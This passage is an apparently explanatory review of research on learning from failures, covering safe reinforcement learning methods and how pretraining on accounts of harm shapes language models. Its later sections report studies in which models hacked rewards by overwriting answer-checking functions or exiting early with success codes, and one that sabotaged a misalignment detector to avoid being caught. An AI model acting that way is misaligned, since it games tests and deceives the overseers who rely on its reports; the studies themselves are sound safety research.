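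A half-trained driving agent might crash on tight bends, while the finished one takes bends well but builds up too much speed on long straights. A predictor trained on the earlier crashes would direct testing to the bends. Uesato and colleagues accept that their method is insufficient if the finished agent's failures are nothing like the earlier ones, and suggest running random tests alongside it. That at most doubles the work, but random tests are a weak safeguard against failures this rare.

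In these experiments, the people testing the agent use the predictor, and the agent itself learns nothing from it. An agent could use a predictor directly by declining to start from the states with the highest predicted risk. In the worked example, an agent that declined 1% of its tasks this way would halve its failures.

### Matching the good and moving away from the bad

An agent can also learn from recordings of others. In imitation learning, it copies what a demonstrator did. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers what reward the demonstrator seemed to be pursuing, then learns to pursue it too. Most such methods use only recordings of success, but in 2016 Shiarlis and colleagues extended one of them to failures. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that their method describes each recording by a list of features and looks for a policy whose features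 resemble those of the successes and differ from those of the failures. It focuses on the successes first and the failures later.

For example, suppose that robot waiters that deliver their drinks successfully move at 1 metre a second and stay 1.5 metres from guests, while those that spill them move at the same speed but pass within 0.4 metres of them. The successes alone cannot show whether speed or distance matters, but comparing them with the failures suggests that distance does.

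The method needs somebody to label each recording as a success or a failure. According to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), it also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If drinks spilled because the floor was wet, and wetness is not one of those features, the agent cannot learn to avoid wet floors. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a version with a deep neural network, which can represent more complicated rewards. *TW-CRL* (2025) objects that the 2016 method does not fully analyse the patterns in failures, and proposes a reward that also depends on when things happen in successful and failed recordings.

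Researchers often have a few recordings that they know to be bad and many more that nobody has sorted. SafeDICE (Jang et al., 2023) learns from both. According to *SafeMIL* (2025), it estimates how often the preferred behaviour would visit each state and take each action there, then trains an agent to do the same. The idea resembles subtracting the bad recordings from the unsorted ones. Suppose that cars brake at an amber light 60% of the time in the unsorted recordings and 10% of the time in the bad ones, and that a third of the unsorted recordings are bad. The remaining drivers must then brake (0.60 − ⅓ × 0.10) ÷ ⅔ = 85% of the time. If the researchers wrongly put the bad share at a fifth, the answer would be 72.5%, and the agent would drive through the light almost twice as often as the good drivers do.

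*SafeMIL* and *OSIL* (2026), two successors, also start from a few undesirable recordings and many unsorted ones. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, criticise SafeDICE for depending heavily on the quality of the unsorted recordings. If the unsorted drivers are mediocre, what remains after the subtraction may be mediocre as well. Their own method, ContraDICE, adds a small set of good recordings and trains the policy π to minimise

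D(π ‖ good) − α × D(π ‖ bad)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's pattern of states and actions is from the pattern in a set of recordings. It is zero when the two are identical. The first term therefore pulls the agent towards the good recordings, and the second pushes it away from the bad ones. α sets the strength of the push. Hoang and colleagues prove that when α is at most 1 the problem stays convex, so it has no local minima that are worse than the best solution.

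For example, good drivers might pass a parked truck on the left and right equally often, while 80% of the bad recordings show a driver passing on the right. With α = 0, the agent ignores the bad recordings and splits its choices evenly. With α = 0.5, it minimizes the formula by going left 80% of the time. With α = 0.9, it would hardly ever go right, although good drivers do so safely half the time.

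Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 sets of recordings from simulated robots that walk, handle objects or work in a kitchen. Random movement scores 0 and an expert scores roughly 100. ContraDICE averaged 94.1, compared with 78.8 for the same method without the bad recordings. Most of the learning came from the good recordings, but the bad ones helped greatly on some tasks, raising the score from 34.5 to 92.1 on one set for moving an object with a robot hand. SafeDICE averaged 19.5, but this comparison is harsh because its designers did not intend it to use good recordings.

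These scores measure skill and are weak evidence of safety. The "bad" recordings in the walking tasks came from robots that moved at random or with middling ability, so the agents learned more about avoiding clumsy movement than about avoiding catastrophe. The results therefore leave open whether an agent can avoid serious harm by learning from recordings of failure.

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that needs no labelled failures. It uses recordings of a careful expert, who may be slow, and of a fast expert, who may take risks. The agent imitates the fast expert as closely as it can, but may take an action in a given state only if the careful expert's recordings show that action in that state. If the careful expert uses the motorway once in 100 trips and the fast one uses it every time, the agent may use it every time. Older methods also match how often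 the careful expert does each thing, which makes the agent slow. The researchers prove that a policy that follows the rule exactly would, with high probability, never enter an unsafe region, though a trained policy follows it only approximately. In tests, which included a real mobile robot, the trained policies balanced safety and performance better than those from the other methods the researchers tried.

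When a danger is lethal, an agent has good reason to learn from safe examples as well as failures. A list of past accidents omits those that have not happened yet, so an agent that only avoids what is on the list will treat unfamiliar situations as safe. An agent confined to what a careful expert has done will treat them as dangerous, but it can never do anything the expert has not shown it, even something harmless.

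### Taking knowledge of danger to a new task

The methods so far mostly use failures from the task the agent has to do. It would be more useful to learn about danger once and apply that knowledge to other tasks, as a child who has been warned about one cliff can avoid others. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate how near a state is to failure. After each episode, they counted the actions from each state to the failure that followed. If a run ended in a collision at step 20, the state at step 17 got the label 3. For any state, the network learns to estimate the probability that failure is one step away, two steps away, and so on up to a fixed horizon. The agent receives these probabilities along with its ordinary observations and learns how to respond to them.

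In a driving simulator, adding the estimates to a standard safe-RL algorithm raised the share of successful trips from about 9% to 47% and reduced the total penalty for collisions during training from 2,715 to 1,997. The results varied widely between runs. The network learned from all of the agent's training experience, including that of its earlier, worse policies. The agent did less well when the network learned only from the current policy's experience, which again suggests that the mistakes of weaker versions are worth keeping.

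To test transfer, Mani and colleagues trained the network while a simulated robot learned to press buttons in the right order among hazards, then gave it to a robot that had to reach a target. The second robot learned faster and came within its safety limit sooner than a robot without the network. But when the researchers froze the network, the robot ended up worse than one whose network had learned on the new task from the start, because the hazards were arranged differently. When they let the transferred network keep learning, the robot did as well in the end and still became safe sooner. Knowledge of danger from the first task helped the robot early on, but it still had to make some mistakes in the new task to correct that knowledge.

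The network's fixed horizon makes it miss dangers that are too many steps away. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. The network rates the start of the track as safe because the unsafe state is beyond its horizon, although the agent can no longer escape. It would detect the danger only long after the agent had entered the track.

An agent can also bring a complete policy with it instead of a predictor. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy from a simulator or from old recordings. The agent then tries to improve on it in the real environment and falls back on it when the risk gets too high. Each episode has a budget d for the cost the agent may incur. Before each action the agent adds up two amounts, ignoring a discount for later costs:

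cost so far + worst-case cost of taking this action and then following the cautious policy

Before acting, the agent adds the action's worst case to the amount of its budget, d, that it has already used. If the total is below d, it takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. For example, if the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4, it may take an action with a worst case of 5 but not one with a worst case of 7. The agent estimates these worst cases with a model of its surroundings that it improves after every episode, and it raises the estimates wherever the model is uncertain.

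Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policy under altered physics in five simulated tasks, then let the agent learn under the true physics. Of the methods tested, only theirs, SOOPER, stayed within the budget on every task throughout learning. They also tried it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car began with a policy from a physics simulator and, over five repeats, learned to earn about twice as much reward while staying within its budget. Making mistakes in simulation first apparently spared the real car a good deal of damage.

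Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent keeps to its budget with high probability under two demanding conditions. The cautious policy must be safe in every version of the world the agent initially considers possible, and the real world must be one of those versions. The budget limits only average cost, so it can allow an occasional collision. If the researchers set it to zero, as a true catastrophe would require, no action could pass the test, because the total can never be less than zero. The agent would then follow the cautious policy for ever and learn nothing new.

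In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) similarly split the work between two policies. They train a safety policy in a simulator, where they can restart the agent in any situation, including very dangerous ones. A second policy then explores, and the safety policy takes control whenever its estimates suggest that it might soon be unable to prevent a failure. They tested this on a simulated pole balanced on a cart and a simulated drone, both of which fail if the agent does nothing. They report that mistakes fell to a minimum, which is encouraging but does not guarantee safety.

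Their method works because keeping a drone in the air takes much the same skill wherever the drone is. They also describe a weakness of using neural networks to judge danger. A network's estimates change smoothly from one state to the next, so it can rate a state with no escape nearly as safe as an escapable one next to it. They therefore add a separate measure of how close the robot is to failure, which its sensors must supply.

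### When the failures belong to a different agent

An agent that learns from its ancestors or from a simulator may differ from them in skill, body or surroundings. Uesato and colleagues' experiments show that a difference in skill quickly makes old records less useful. They restarted each fully trained humanoid from the postures in which its earlier versions had fallen. This took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a new fall, far fewer than random testing but about 300 times as many as the predictor needed. One of the five humanoids had learned to handle all the recorded postures but could still fall from others. The predictor did better because it learned what the bad postures had in common.

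Learning between agents with different bodies has been tested less. In the experiments above, the agent that failed and the one that learned had much the same body, apart from changes in the simulated physics. Braking distances show how a different body could make a difference. From 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres, while a lorry that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40. A predictor trained on the car's crashes would rate a gap of 30 metres as safe, and a lorry relying on it would crash. A predictor trained on the lorry's crashes would make the car leave too large a gap, which would only slow it down. Knowledge from a clumsier body is therefore safer to inherit, and clumsier agents also supply the most failures to learn from.

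The surroundings can also differ, as they did for Mani's robot when the hazards were rearranged. SOOPER allows for this by covering many possible versions of the world at once, but someone has to decide how wide the range should be. The proof no longer applies if the range is too narrow, and if it is very wide, there may be no policy that is safe in every version.

### Wrong labels

A simulator can tell without error whether a robot has fallen. Outside a simulator, people have to decide which recordings count as failures. Hoang and colleagues list this as a limitation because their method assumes accurate labels. Suppose that, in the parked truck example, half of the recordings labelled as bad actually show good drivers, who pass on either side equally often. The bad set would then show drivers passing on the right 65% of the time instead of 80%. With α = 0.5, the agent would go left 65%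 of the time instead of 80%, so the wrong labels would remove half of what it learned from the failures.

A correct label can also mislead an agent, because it usually covers a whole recording, and most of a recording that ends in a crash shows ordinary driving. A method that compares bad recordings with unsorted ones can discount whatever is common in both, such as stopping at red lights. It cannot easily discount coincidences, which are likely with only ten bad recordings. If most of the crashes happened to involve a wet road and a left turn, the agent may learn to avoid left turns, much as a person can attribute a real injury to the wrong cue.

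Seo and colleagues' method does not need labelled failures, but it depends on the careful expert having been careful throughout. If that expert once ran a red light without harm, the method could treat running red lights as permitted, and the agent might then do it as often as the fast expert does.

### Agents that become too cautious to learn

Mani and colleagues demonstrated excess caution in a small grid world, an island surrounded by water. The agent had to reach a goal square, and each fall into the water ended the episode with a penalty. Early in training it fell in often, and its network soon predicted a bad outcome from every square, without distinguishing the dangerous squares from the safe ones. The agent learned to shuttle between two or three squares near the start, where it avoided the water but seldom reached the goal. A second agent, trained with information on how far each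 square was from the water, explored more of the island and learned a good route.

This happened to an agent that learned from its own failures, but learning from a weaker agent's failures could have the same effect. Uesato and colleagues note that a predictor trained on weak agents typically overestimates the risk to a strong one. This matters little to a tester, who can still use the predictor's ranking of states. But an agent that refused every state above a fixed level of predicted risk would turn down many tasks it had since learned to do.

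Lipton and colleagues calculated that adding a fear model of strength λ reduces an agent's average reward by at most λε, if the reward is at most 1 per step and the best policy spends no more than a share ε of its time in danger zones. With ε = 2%, the loss is at most 0.01 per step when λ = 0.5, but could be as much as 0.8 when λ = 40, the value they used in the hill game. A strong fear is therefore harmless only if a good agent rarely needs to go near the danger, whereas a surgical robot or rescue drone has to do so routinely.

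An agent that avoids a state collects no evidence about it, so its false fears last, just as people in Lindström and Olsson's experiment kept choosing the picture they had seen somebody else choose. SOOPER counters this by adding a reward bonus for visiting states that its model is unsure about, as long as the cautious policy can still take over within the budget. The agent keeps testing the limits of what it believes to be safe, without needing a human to approve each step. This would not correct a false fear of something the agent cannot try even once.

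## Machine agents that read about dangers

People told by an experimenter that a coloured square means a shock respond to the square at once, because they already know what the words mean. An RL agent starts without that knowledge, so researchers have had to teach agents to connect a safety rule in ordinary English with what they sense. Language models, programs that learn to predict text, easily pick up the meaning of a warning, but training them on an account of harm may also teach them to do the harmful thing.

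### From a sentence to a map of forbidden squares

Programmers usually give safety rules to RL agents as formulas. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) instead trained an agent to follow rules written as sentences. They built a test world called HazardWorld, whose simpler version is a grid of 13 × 13 squares. The agent collects a ball, a box and a key, worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and sees only the 7 × 7 squares around it. Some squares contain lava, water or grass.

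Each run comes with one written rule. The rule may limit how often the agent can enter one kind of square, set a minimum distance from that kind of square, or forbid entering it after some earlier event. The researchers paid online workers to explain such rules as if to a friend, and threw out useless answers such as "asdf". That left 984 rules for the grid.

The agent has two neural networks. The first, the constraint interpreter, takes the sentence and the agent's current view and produces

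- a mask, which is a 7 × 7 table with a 1 in every square that the rule makes dangerous and a 0 everywhere else
- a limit h, the number of times the agent may enter such a square.

The second network chooses the agent's moves. It takes the view, the mask, the limit and another table, in which every dangerous square holds the number

entries so far − h

If the rule allows five steps on lava and the agent has taken three, every lava square in view holds −2. A value of 0 means the agent has used up its allowance, and a positive value counts the steps beyond it. For a rule such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass", the interpreter also records the squares the agent has visited. Its mask starts marking water once the agent steps on grass.

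The researchers first trained the interpreter on runs in which an agent moved at random and often broke the rules. They knew the correct mask and limit for each view, and they adjusted the interpreter until its answers were close to the correct ones. They then trained the second network, using the interpreter's masks to decide when the agent had done something dangerous.

The test used new maps and 197 rules in wording the agent had never seen. The key's value also changed from 3 points to −3, so the agent had to learn a new task while obeying the rules, with no penalty signal to correct it. The researchers compared it with an agent whose single network took in the sentence and the view together, an agent that pursued only reward, and one that moved at random.

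The agent with the interpreter earned up to 11 times as much reward as the alternatives and had up to 1.8 times fewer violations beyond the limit. Even a 1.8-fold reduction would only turn nine excess violations into five, and Yang and colleagues say HazardWorld is far from solved. In a harder version with a simulated robot, the randomly moving agent had few violations only because it hardly moved. A violation count therefore means little without the reward, since an agent that does nothing will obey almost any prohibition.

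With the written rule, the agent didn't have to discover the danger during the new task. But the interpreter had learned what "lava" refers to from thousands of runs in which an agent stumbled into it. Similarly, the volunteers in instructed-fear experiments had felt pain before anyone warned them about a shock.

### Rules about a whole journey

Some rules depend on all the agent's earlier steps, so a mask that marks dangerous squares can't represent them. For example, an agent might start with 20 health points, lose 3 for each step on lava and 2 for each step on grass, and regain 1 for each step on water. If it has stepped on lava five times and water three times, it has 8 points left, and four steps on grass will kill it.

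Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, compared the rule with the whole run. They let an agent move at random, and a program described each run with template sentences stating which rules the agent had broken. They then trained one network to turn a run into a list of numbers, H, and another to turn a rule into a list of the same length, L. Training made the two lists point in similar directions when the run broke the rule. Apart from a scaling factor, the measure is

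similarity = (H · L) ÷ (|H| |L|)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. If the similarity passes a threshold, the system counts the rule as broken. It caught about 98% of violations, though about one alarm in five was false.

Another network distributed the cost of breaking the rule over earlier steps. When the rule was not to touch lava more than eight times, the network assigned almost no cost to ordinary floor, and the cost of touching lava was highest at the eighth touch, when one more would break the rule. Dong and colleagues trained some agents with these estimated costs and others with the true cost, which came only when the agent broke the rule and the run ended. The table gives the average probability that an agent broke its rule during a run.

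| Task | Training algorithm | With the true cost | With costs estimated from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 28% |
| Grid | CPPO-PID | 40% | 28% |
| Grid | FOCOPS | 58% | 48% |
| Robot navigation | PPO-Lagrangian | 26% | 19% |
| Robot navigation | CPPO-PID | 35% | 11% |
| Robot navigation | FOCOPS | 41% | 10% |

The estimated costs worked better than the true cost in every row, without reducing the reward, because the true cost came too late to show which earlier steps had led to the violation. When the researchers stopped spreading the blame over earlier steps, the figure in the first row rose from 28% to 56%, almost as high as with the true cost. Without further training, the system also did about as well as true costs in a new grid world with a wall of lava.

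Even the safest of these agents broke its rule in one run out of ten. That failure rate would be tolerable for a robot that might bump into a vase, but not for one that might fall off a cliff.

### Writing the rule as a program

A language model has learned from its training text what words such as "collision" mean, so it might replace an interpreter trained on violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a system that turns the agent's observations into text and uses language models to predict when the agent has broken a rule. The agent gets no ground-truth signal of violations. The system sometimes mistakes a risky but permitted action for a violation, which makes the agent more cautious than the rule requires.

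Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, used a language model in another way, to help agents learn from recordings in which almost nothing goes wrong. Such recordings are common because operators stop a robot before it hits something, but they are misleading. A car travelling at 20 metres a second, 15 metres from a wall, has not crashed yet but can no longer stop in time. If the recording leaves out the operator's intervention, the car's last position looks safe.

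The method, called PROCO, has four steps:

1. A language model takes a written description of the task and its dangers and writes a function that labels each state as safe or unsafe. Its instructions are to be stricter than the description.
2. The researchers check the function against the safe recordings and up to 100 unsafe examples, and return any mistakes to the language model for another attempt.
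3. Other networks learn from the recordings how the robot moves.
4. From recorded positions, the system simulates what the robot might do next. The function labels the simulated accidents, and the agent learns which positions lead to them.

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing algorithms and tested them on 17 simulated tasks. The algorithms were safe on 2, 1 and 0 of the tasks without PROCO, and on 8, 12 and 15 with it. The standard for safety was generous, because an agent could spend up to ten steps per run in unsafe states and still count as safe.

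The improvement in safety also reduced performance. The average reward of the algorithm that went from none to 15 safe tasks fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale set by the lowest and highest rewards in the recordings. A fall was expected because some of the unsafe agents had earned their reward by ignoring the danger, but at 0.14 the agent achieved little.

Safety got much worse when the researchers dropped the step that used the 100 unsafe examples to check whether the language model had understood the written warning. The warning replaced most of the accidents that the agent would otherwise have needed, but somebody still had to collect a few for this check. Safety also depended on the language model, with DeepSeek R1 producing less safe agents than o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

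### Connecting the words to the world

An agent can use a rule only if it can tell when the rule applies. Researchers call this the grounding problem. It is easy in the grid worlds because a code gives the contents of every square, whereas a robot with a camera has to recognise lava in a picture, even in poor light or from an unfamiliar angle.

Robot builders have mostly used language to tell robots what to achieve. *From Words to Safety* (2025) notes that only a handful of projects had tried to derive explicit safety limits from it. One recent design, *NORM-Nav* (2026), uses a language model to sort standing rules and momentary instructions into a fixed format. It then locates the relevant objects with a camera and a laser scanner and adds the rules to the map the robot uses to plan its route. The result is essentially HazardWorld's mask, built from real sensor data.

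Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested grounding more directly. They used CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. While a simulated car learned to drive, CLIP compared images of the scene with descriptions of good and bad situations, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The car received a small bonus when the good descriptions scored high. If the score for the bad descriptions rose before a crash, it could serve as a warning.

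On a simulated racetrack, CLIP's scores did not rise before collisions. The test used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen moment in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision has a higher score than a randomly chosen other moment. A useless signal gets 0.5. CLIP's AUCs were all between 0.149 and 0.497, so its scores tended to be lower before a crash. Counting how long the car had been driving did better, at 0.512 to 0.614. A confidence measure built from the CLIP scores could detect contact already in progress, with an AUC of about 0.8.

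The effect on safety in another driving simulator was mixed. Tetteh and Fleming call a run a catastrophe if its collision cost exceeds four times the allowed budget.

| Setting | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The improvement on the hard setting is large, but part of it may come from cars that barely drove. With CLIP, cars had no collisions but made almost no progress in 28.6% of the hard runs, compared with 5.2% without it. Two sets of cars trained in the same way also differed by about 8 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Tetteh and Fleming did not measure whether CLIP gave any advance warning in this simulator. A newer vision model might predict crashes that CLIP cannot.

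Understanding a rule does not guarantee that a system can plan around it, either. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence restrictions to standard planning problems. Performance consistently fell by half across the four language models they tested, all advanced reasoning models at the time. Newer models may do better.

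### What a story about harm teaches a language model

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of text. If the model gave the word that actually came next a probability p, its penalty is

−log p

A language model is trained to predict the next word of a text, and its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is 2.3 when p is 0.1 and 0.1 when p is 0.9. Training reduces the penalty by raising p, whatever the word describes. Training on an account of a harmful act therefore makes the model more likely to produce that act in a similar context, even if the account ends in disaster.

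Suppose a model learns perfectly from 100 stories in which a program finds a flaw in the test it has to pass. In 40 of them the program exploits the flaw, and its owners then shut it down. When the model continues a new story from the discovery of the flaw, it will make the program cheat 40% of the time and correctly predict the shutdown that follows. The punishment comes after the act, so learning about it does not make the act less probable. The model resembles the patient SP, who knew that the blue square predicted shocks but did not sweat when it appeared.

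There are two ways to avoid this. Someone can label each story at the start, such as "bad conduct" for the 40 and "good conduct" for the rest. The model learns to predict cheating after one label and honesty after the other, so it does not cheat when a user supplies the good label. A later stage of training can also penalise the model for cheating, which directly lowers the probability that it cheats. Companies do something like this in post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant by showing it good answers and rewarding the answers that people prefer.

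### Documents about cheating

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how much reading alone can change a model's behavior. Their preliminary 2025 report, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues), focuses on reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that violates the intent of a request. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large sets of documents, one describing a fictional world in which Claude often hacks its rewards and the other a world in which it never does.

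Neither set contained an example of hacking, and both used hacking-related words about equally often, so any difference between the results had to come from what the documents claimed. The researchers trained several models, each on either about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the first set or 92 million from the second. They then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults. The table shows results for XL, the largest model in the main series, and for a separate Haiku model.

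| | No extra documents | "Claude hacks" | "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL: answers that hacked the reward | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku: answers that hacked the reward | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL: reasoning aimed at reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku: reasoning aimed at reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

In one model, the first set of documents roughly doubled the rate of hacking, and the second set, which described an honest Claude, reduced it by about a quarter. Another model did not hack more after the first set, and a third did not hack less after the second. Reasoning aimed at reward rose even after the second set. Hu and colleagues attribute this to passages explaining that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward, so even a text that recommends good conduct can introduce a motive for bad conduct.

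Serious cheating remained rare. In one test, models could pass a programming exercise by overwriting the function that checked their answer. After light further training, the Haiku model trained on "Claude hacks" documents tried this in 0.09% of cases, versus 0.02% for the model trained on neither set. Realistic post-training removed this behaviour almost entirely, though smaller effects on hacking and flattery sometimes survived. The models had also been trained on far more text about one narrow subject than is normal.

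In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues asked whether ordinary writing about AI could have a similar effect. They trained models from scratch, varying how much of the text discussed AI systems that behave well or badly. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's largest. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI noticeably increased misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

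In both studies, a model's behavior moved towards the AI behavior described in the text it read. The documents were all about AI, so the results do not show that every account of harm has this effect. A history of poisonings or a report of a bridge collapse does not describe how a language model behaves. The results give more reason to add accounts of AI that behaves well than to hide accounts of AI that misbehaves.

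### When marking the act as wrong backfires

Anthropic found a case in which labeling an act as harmful made models less likely to avoid it, though such a label should help. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes models first trained on a mixture of 99% ordinary text and 1% synthetic documents explaining how to cheat on programming tests, for example by ending the program early with a code that signals success. The models learned how to cheat from these documents but did not become misaligned at first.

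When reinforcement learning rewarded the models for actually cheating, they became misaligned in ways unrelated to programming tests. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid being caught. Further training on human feedback made that model behave well in conversation but not when programming, which would make its misalignment hard to spot.

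Changing one line of the instructions that the models received during reinforcement learning, to present cheating as acceptable, reduced the final misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the models still cheated more than 99% of the time. The researchers think pretraining had already taught the models that programs which cheat also tend to misbehave in other ways, so a model rewarded for cheating against instructions began to misbehave in those ways too. When the instructions allowed cheating, it no longer implied other misbehaviour.

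This is consistent with the argument for labels. In the imagined stories, the user asks for good conduct and the training never rewards bad conduct, whereas Anthropic's training rewarded an act that the models had learned to regard as wrong. A warning helps when training also steers the model away from the act, but can do harm when training pushes the model towards it. The experiment demonstrated a possible failure; the Claude models that Anthropic had released, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, showed no misalignment on the same tests.

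### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

Removing harmful text before pretraining may make a model's toxicity harder to reduce later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes a series of models trained on increasing amounts of toxic writing, such as insults and abuse. Models that had seen more of it produced more toxic language at first, but they were also better at recognising it, and their internal features for toxicity were less mixed up with other features. Techniques for reducing toxicity worked better on these models, presumably because a feature is easier to suppress when it represents nothing else.

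Too much toxic text seemed to make toxicity harder to control again. The benefit also appeared only after detoxification, so releasing such a model without that step would have made matters worse.

An earlier experiment suggests that removing toxic text from training data only slightly reduces a model's ability to recognise it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared a model trained on a large public collection of text with models trained on filtered versions of it. The strictest of three filters removed about 9% of the text. On average, the model trained on what remained scored 18% lower on tests of how much toxic language it produced and 1% lower on tests of recognising it. That looks like a good exchange if the developer plans no later training, but otherwise what matters is how well the later training works, which these tests did not measure.

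Toxic language is also an easy case, because any model that can write can write an insult. Other harmful text teaches a skill that the model would otherwise lack. Pretraining on instructions for making a nerve agent might help a model recognise a dangerous request, but the model would then contain those instructions, and it would be safe only as long as nobody undid its post-training. A report that the nerve agent killed the people who made it would teach the model about the danger without including the recipe.

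## Machine agents with a teacher in worlds where mistakes are permanent

A recording or a written warning can protect an agent only from dangers that somebody has already recorded or described. Suppose an agent with no recording or warning faces two closed doors. One leads to a room where it earns 1 point at every step forever, and the other leads to a trap where it earns nothing forever. The trap is behind the left door in world A and the right door in world B. The agent has no way to find out which world it is in before choosing a door.

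An agent that opens the left door loses everything in world A, and one that opens the right door loses everything in world B. An agent that waits outside earns nothing in either. Choosing at random does not solve the problem. The worlds look the same until a door opens, so any agent, however clever, opens the left door with the same probability p in both. Over T steps, it can expect at most (1 − p)T points in world A and pT in world B. Those add up to T, so in at least one world it can expect no more than T/2.

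*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with this structure, which *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Both papers prove that an agent with a mentor to ask can solve it.

### Guarantees that leave out the trap

Theorists score a learning agent by its regret, which is the reward that the best possible policy would expect over T steps minus the reward that the agent expects:

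Reg(T) = E[best policy's reward] − E[agent's reward]

An agent learns successfully if its regret is sublinear, which means it grows more slowly than T and the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If regret is √T, it reaches 10 after 100 steps (0.1 per step) and 1,000 after a million steps (0.001 per step). In the two-door example, regret is at least T/2 in one of the worlds, so the average loss there never falls below half a point per step.

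Many algorithms nevertheless have proofs of sublinear regret. Some of these proofs assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, and some assume that it returns to the start after every episode, as it can in a simulator. Others compare the agent only with the best that anyone could do from the agent's current state, so an agent in the trap counts as successful because nobody could earn more there. Kosoy points out that algorithms built to meet this standard in a broad enough class of worlds explore at random and eventually enter every trap they come across.

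The usual formulation of safe RL also allows catastrophes, because it limits only the expected total cost, like the budget in Wendl and colleagues' method (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*). If the only cost is a fatal crash, which counts as 1, a limit of 0.01 allows a crash in one run out of a hundred. Researchers can instead require safety at every step, but Kushwaha and colleagues describe this as hard to learn under, and programmers often enforce it with a separate filter. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues criticise another guarantee because it assumes an emergency stop that resets the world whenever the agent has no safe action left, and a drone in the air has no such stop.

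### A human who blocks the action

The most direct help is a person who watches the agent and stops it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. When the agent proposed an action that the human judged catastrophic, the human sent a safe action to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty. The agent therefore learned about the danger from being stopped, without the harm happening.

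Two of the researchers watched the agent themselves for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so that they could react. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate their decisions. They set it to block in uncertain cases and relaxed this only as far as the agent needed in order to learn. The Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. Since Atari games contain no real catastrophes, the researchers chose which events to treat as catastrophes.

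| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | No human or Blocker | Human, then Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | More than 10,000 (0.005 deaths per frame) | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

For comparison, the researchers gave other agents the penalty without the block. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win, yet these agents never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong the cause seems to be forgetting, which Lipton and colleagues had also found in agents that learn from their own falls. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the catastrophic move drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts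 became rarer only when the researchers froze the network, stopping all further learning. This forgetting is harmless if the Blocker stays in place.

The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had never overseen. One of them had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped it every time. Once a human has trained a Blocker to prevent a simple danger, it can evidently protect other agents with no further human work.

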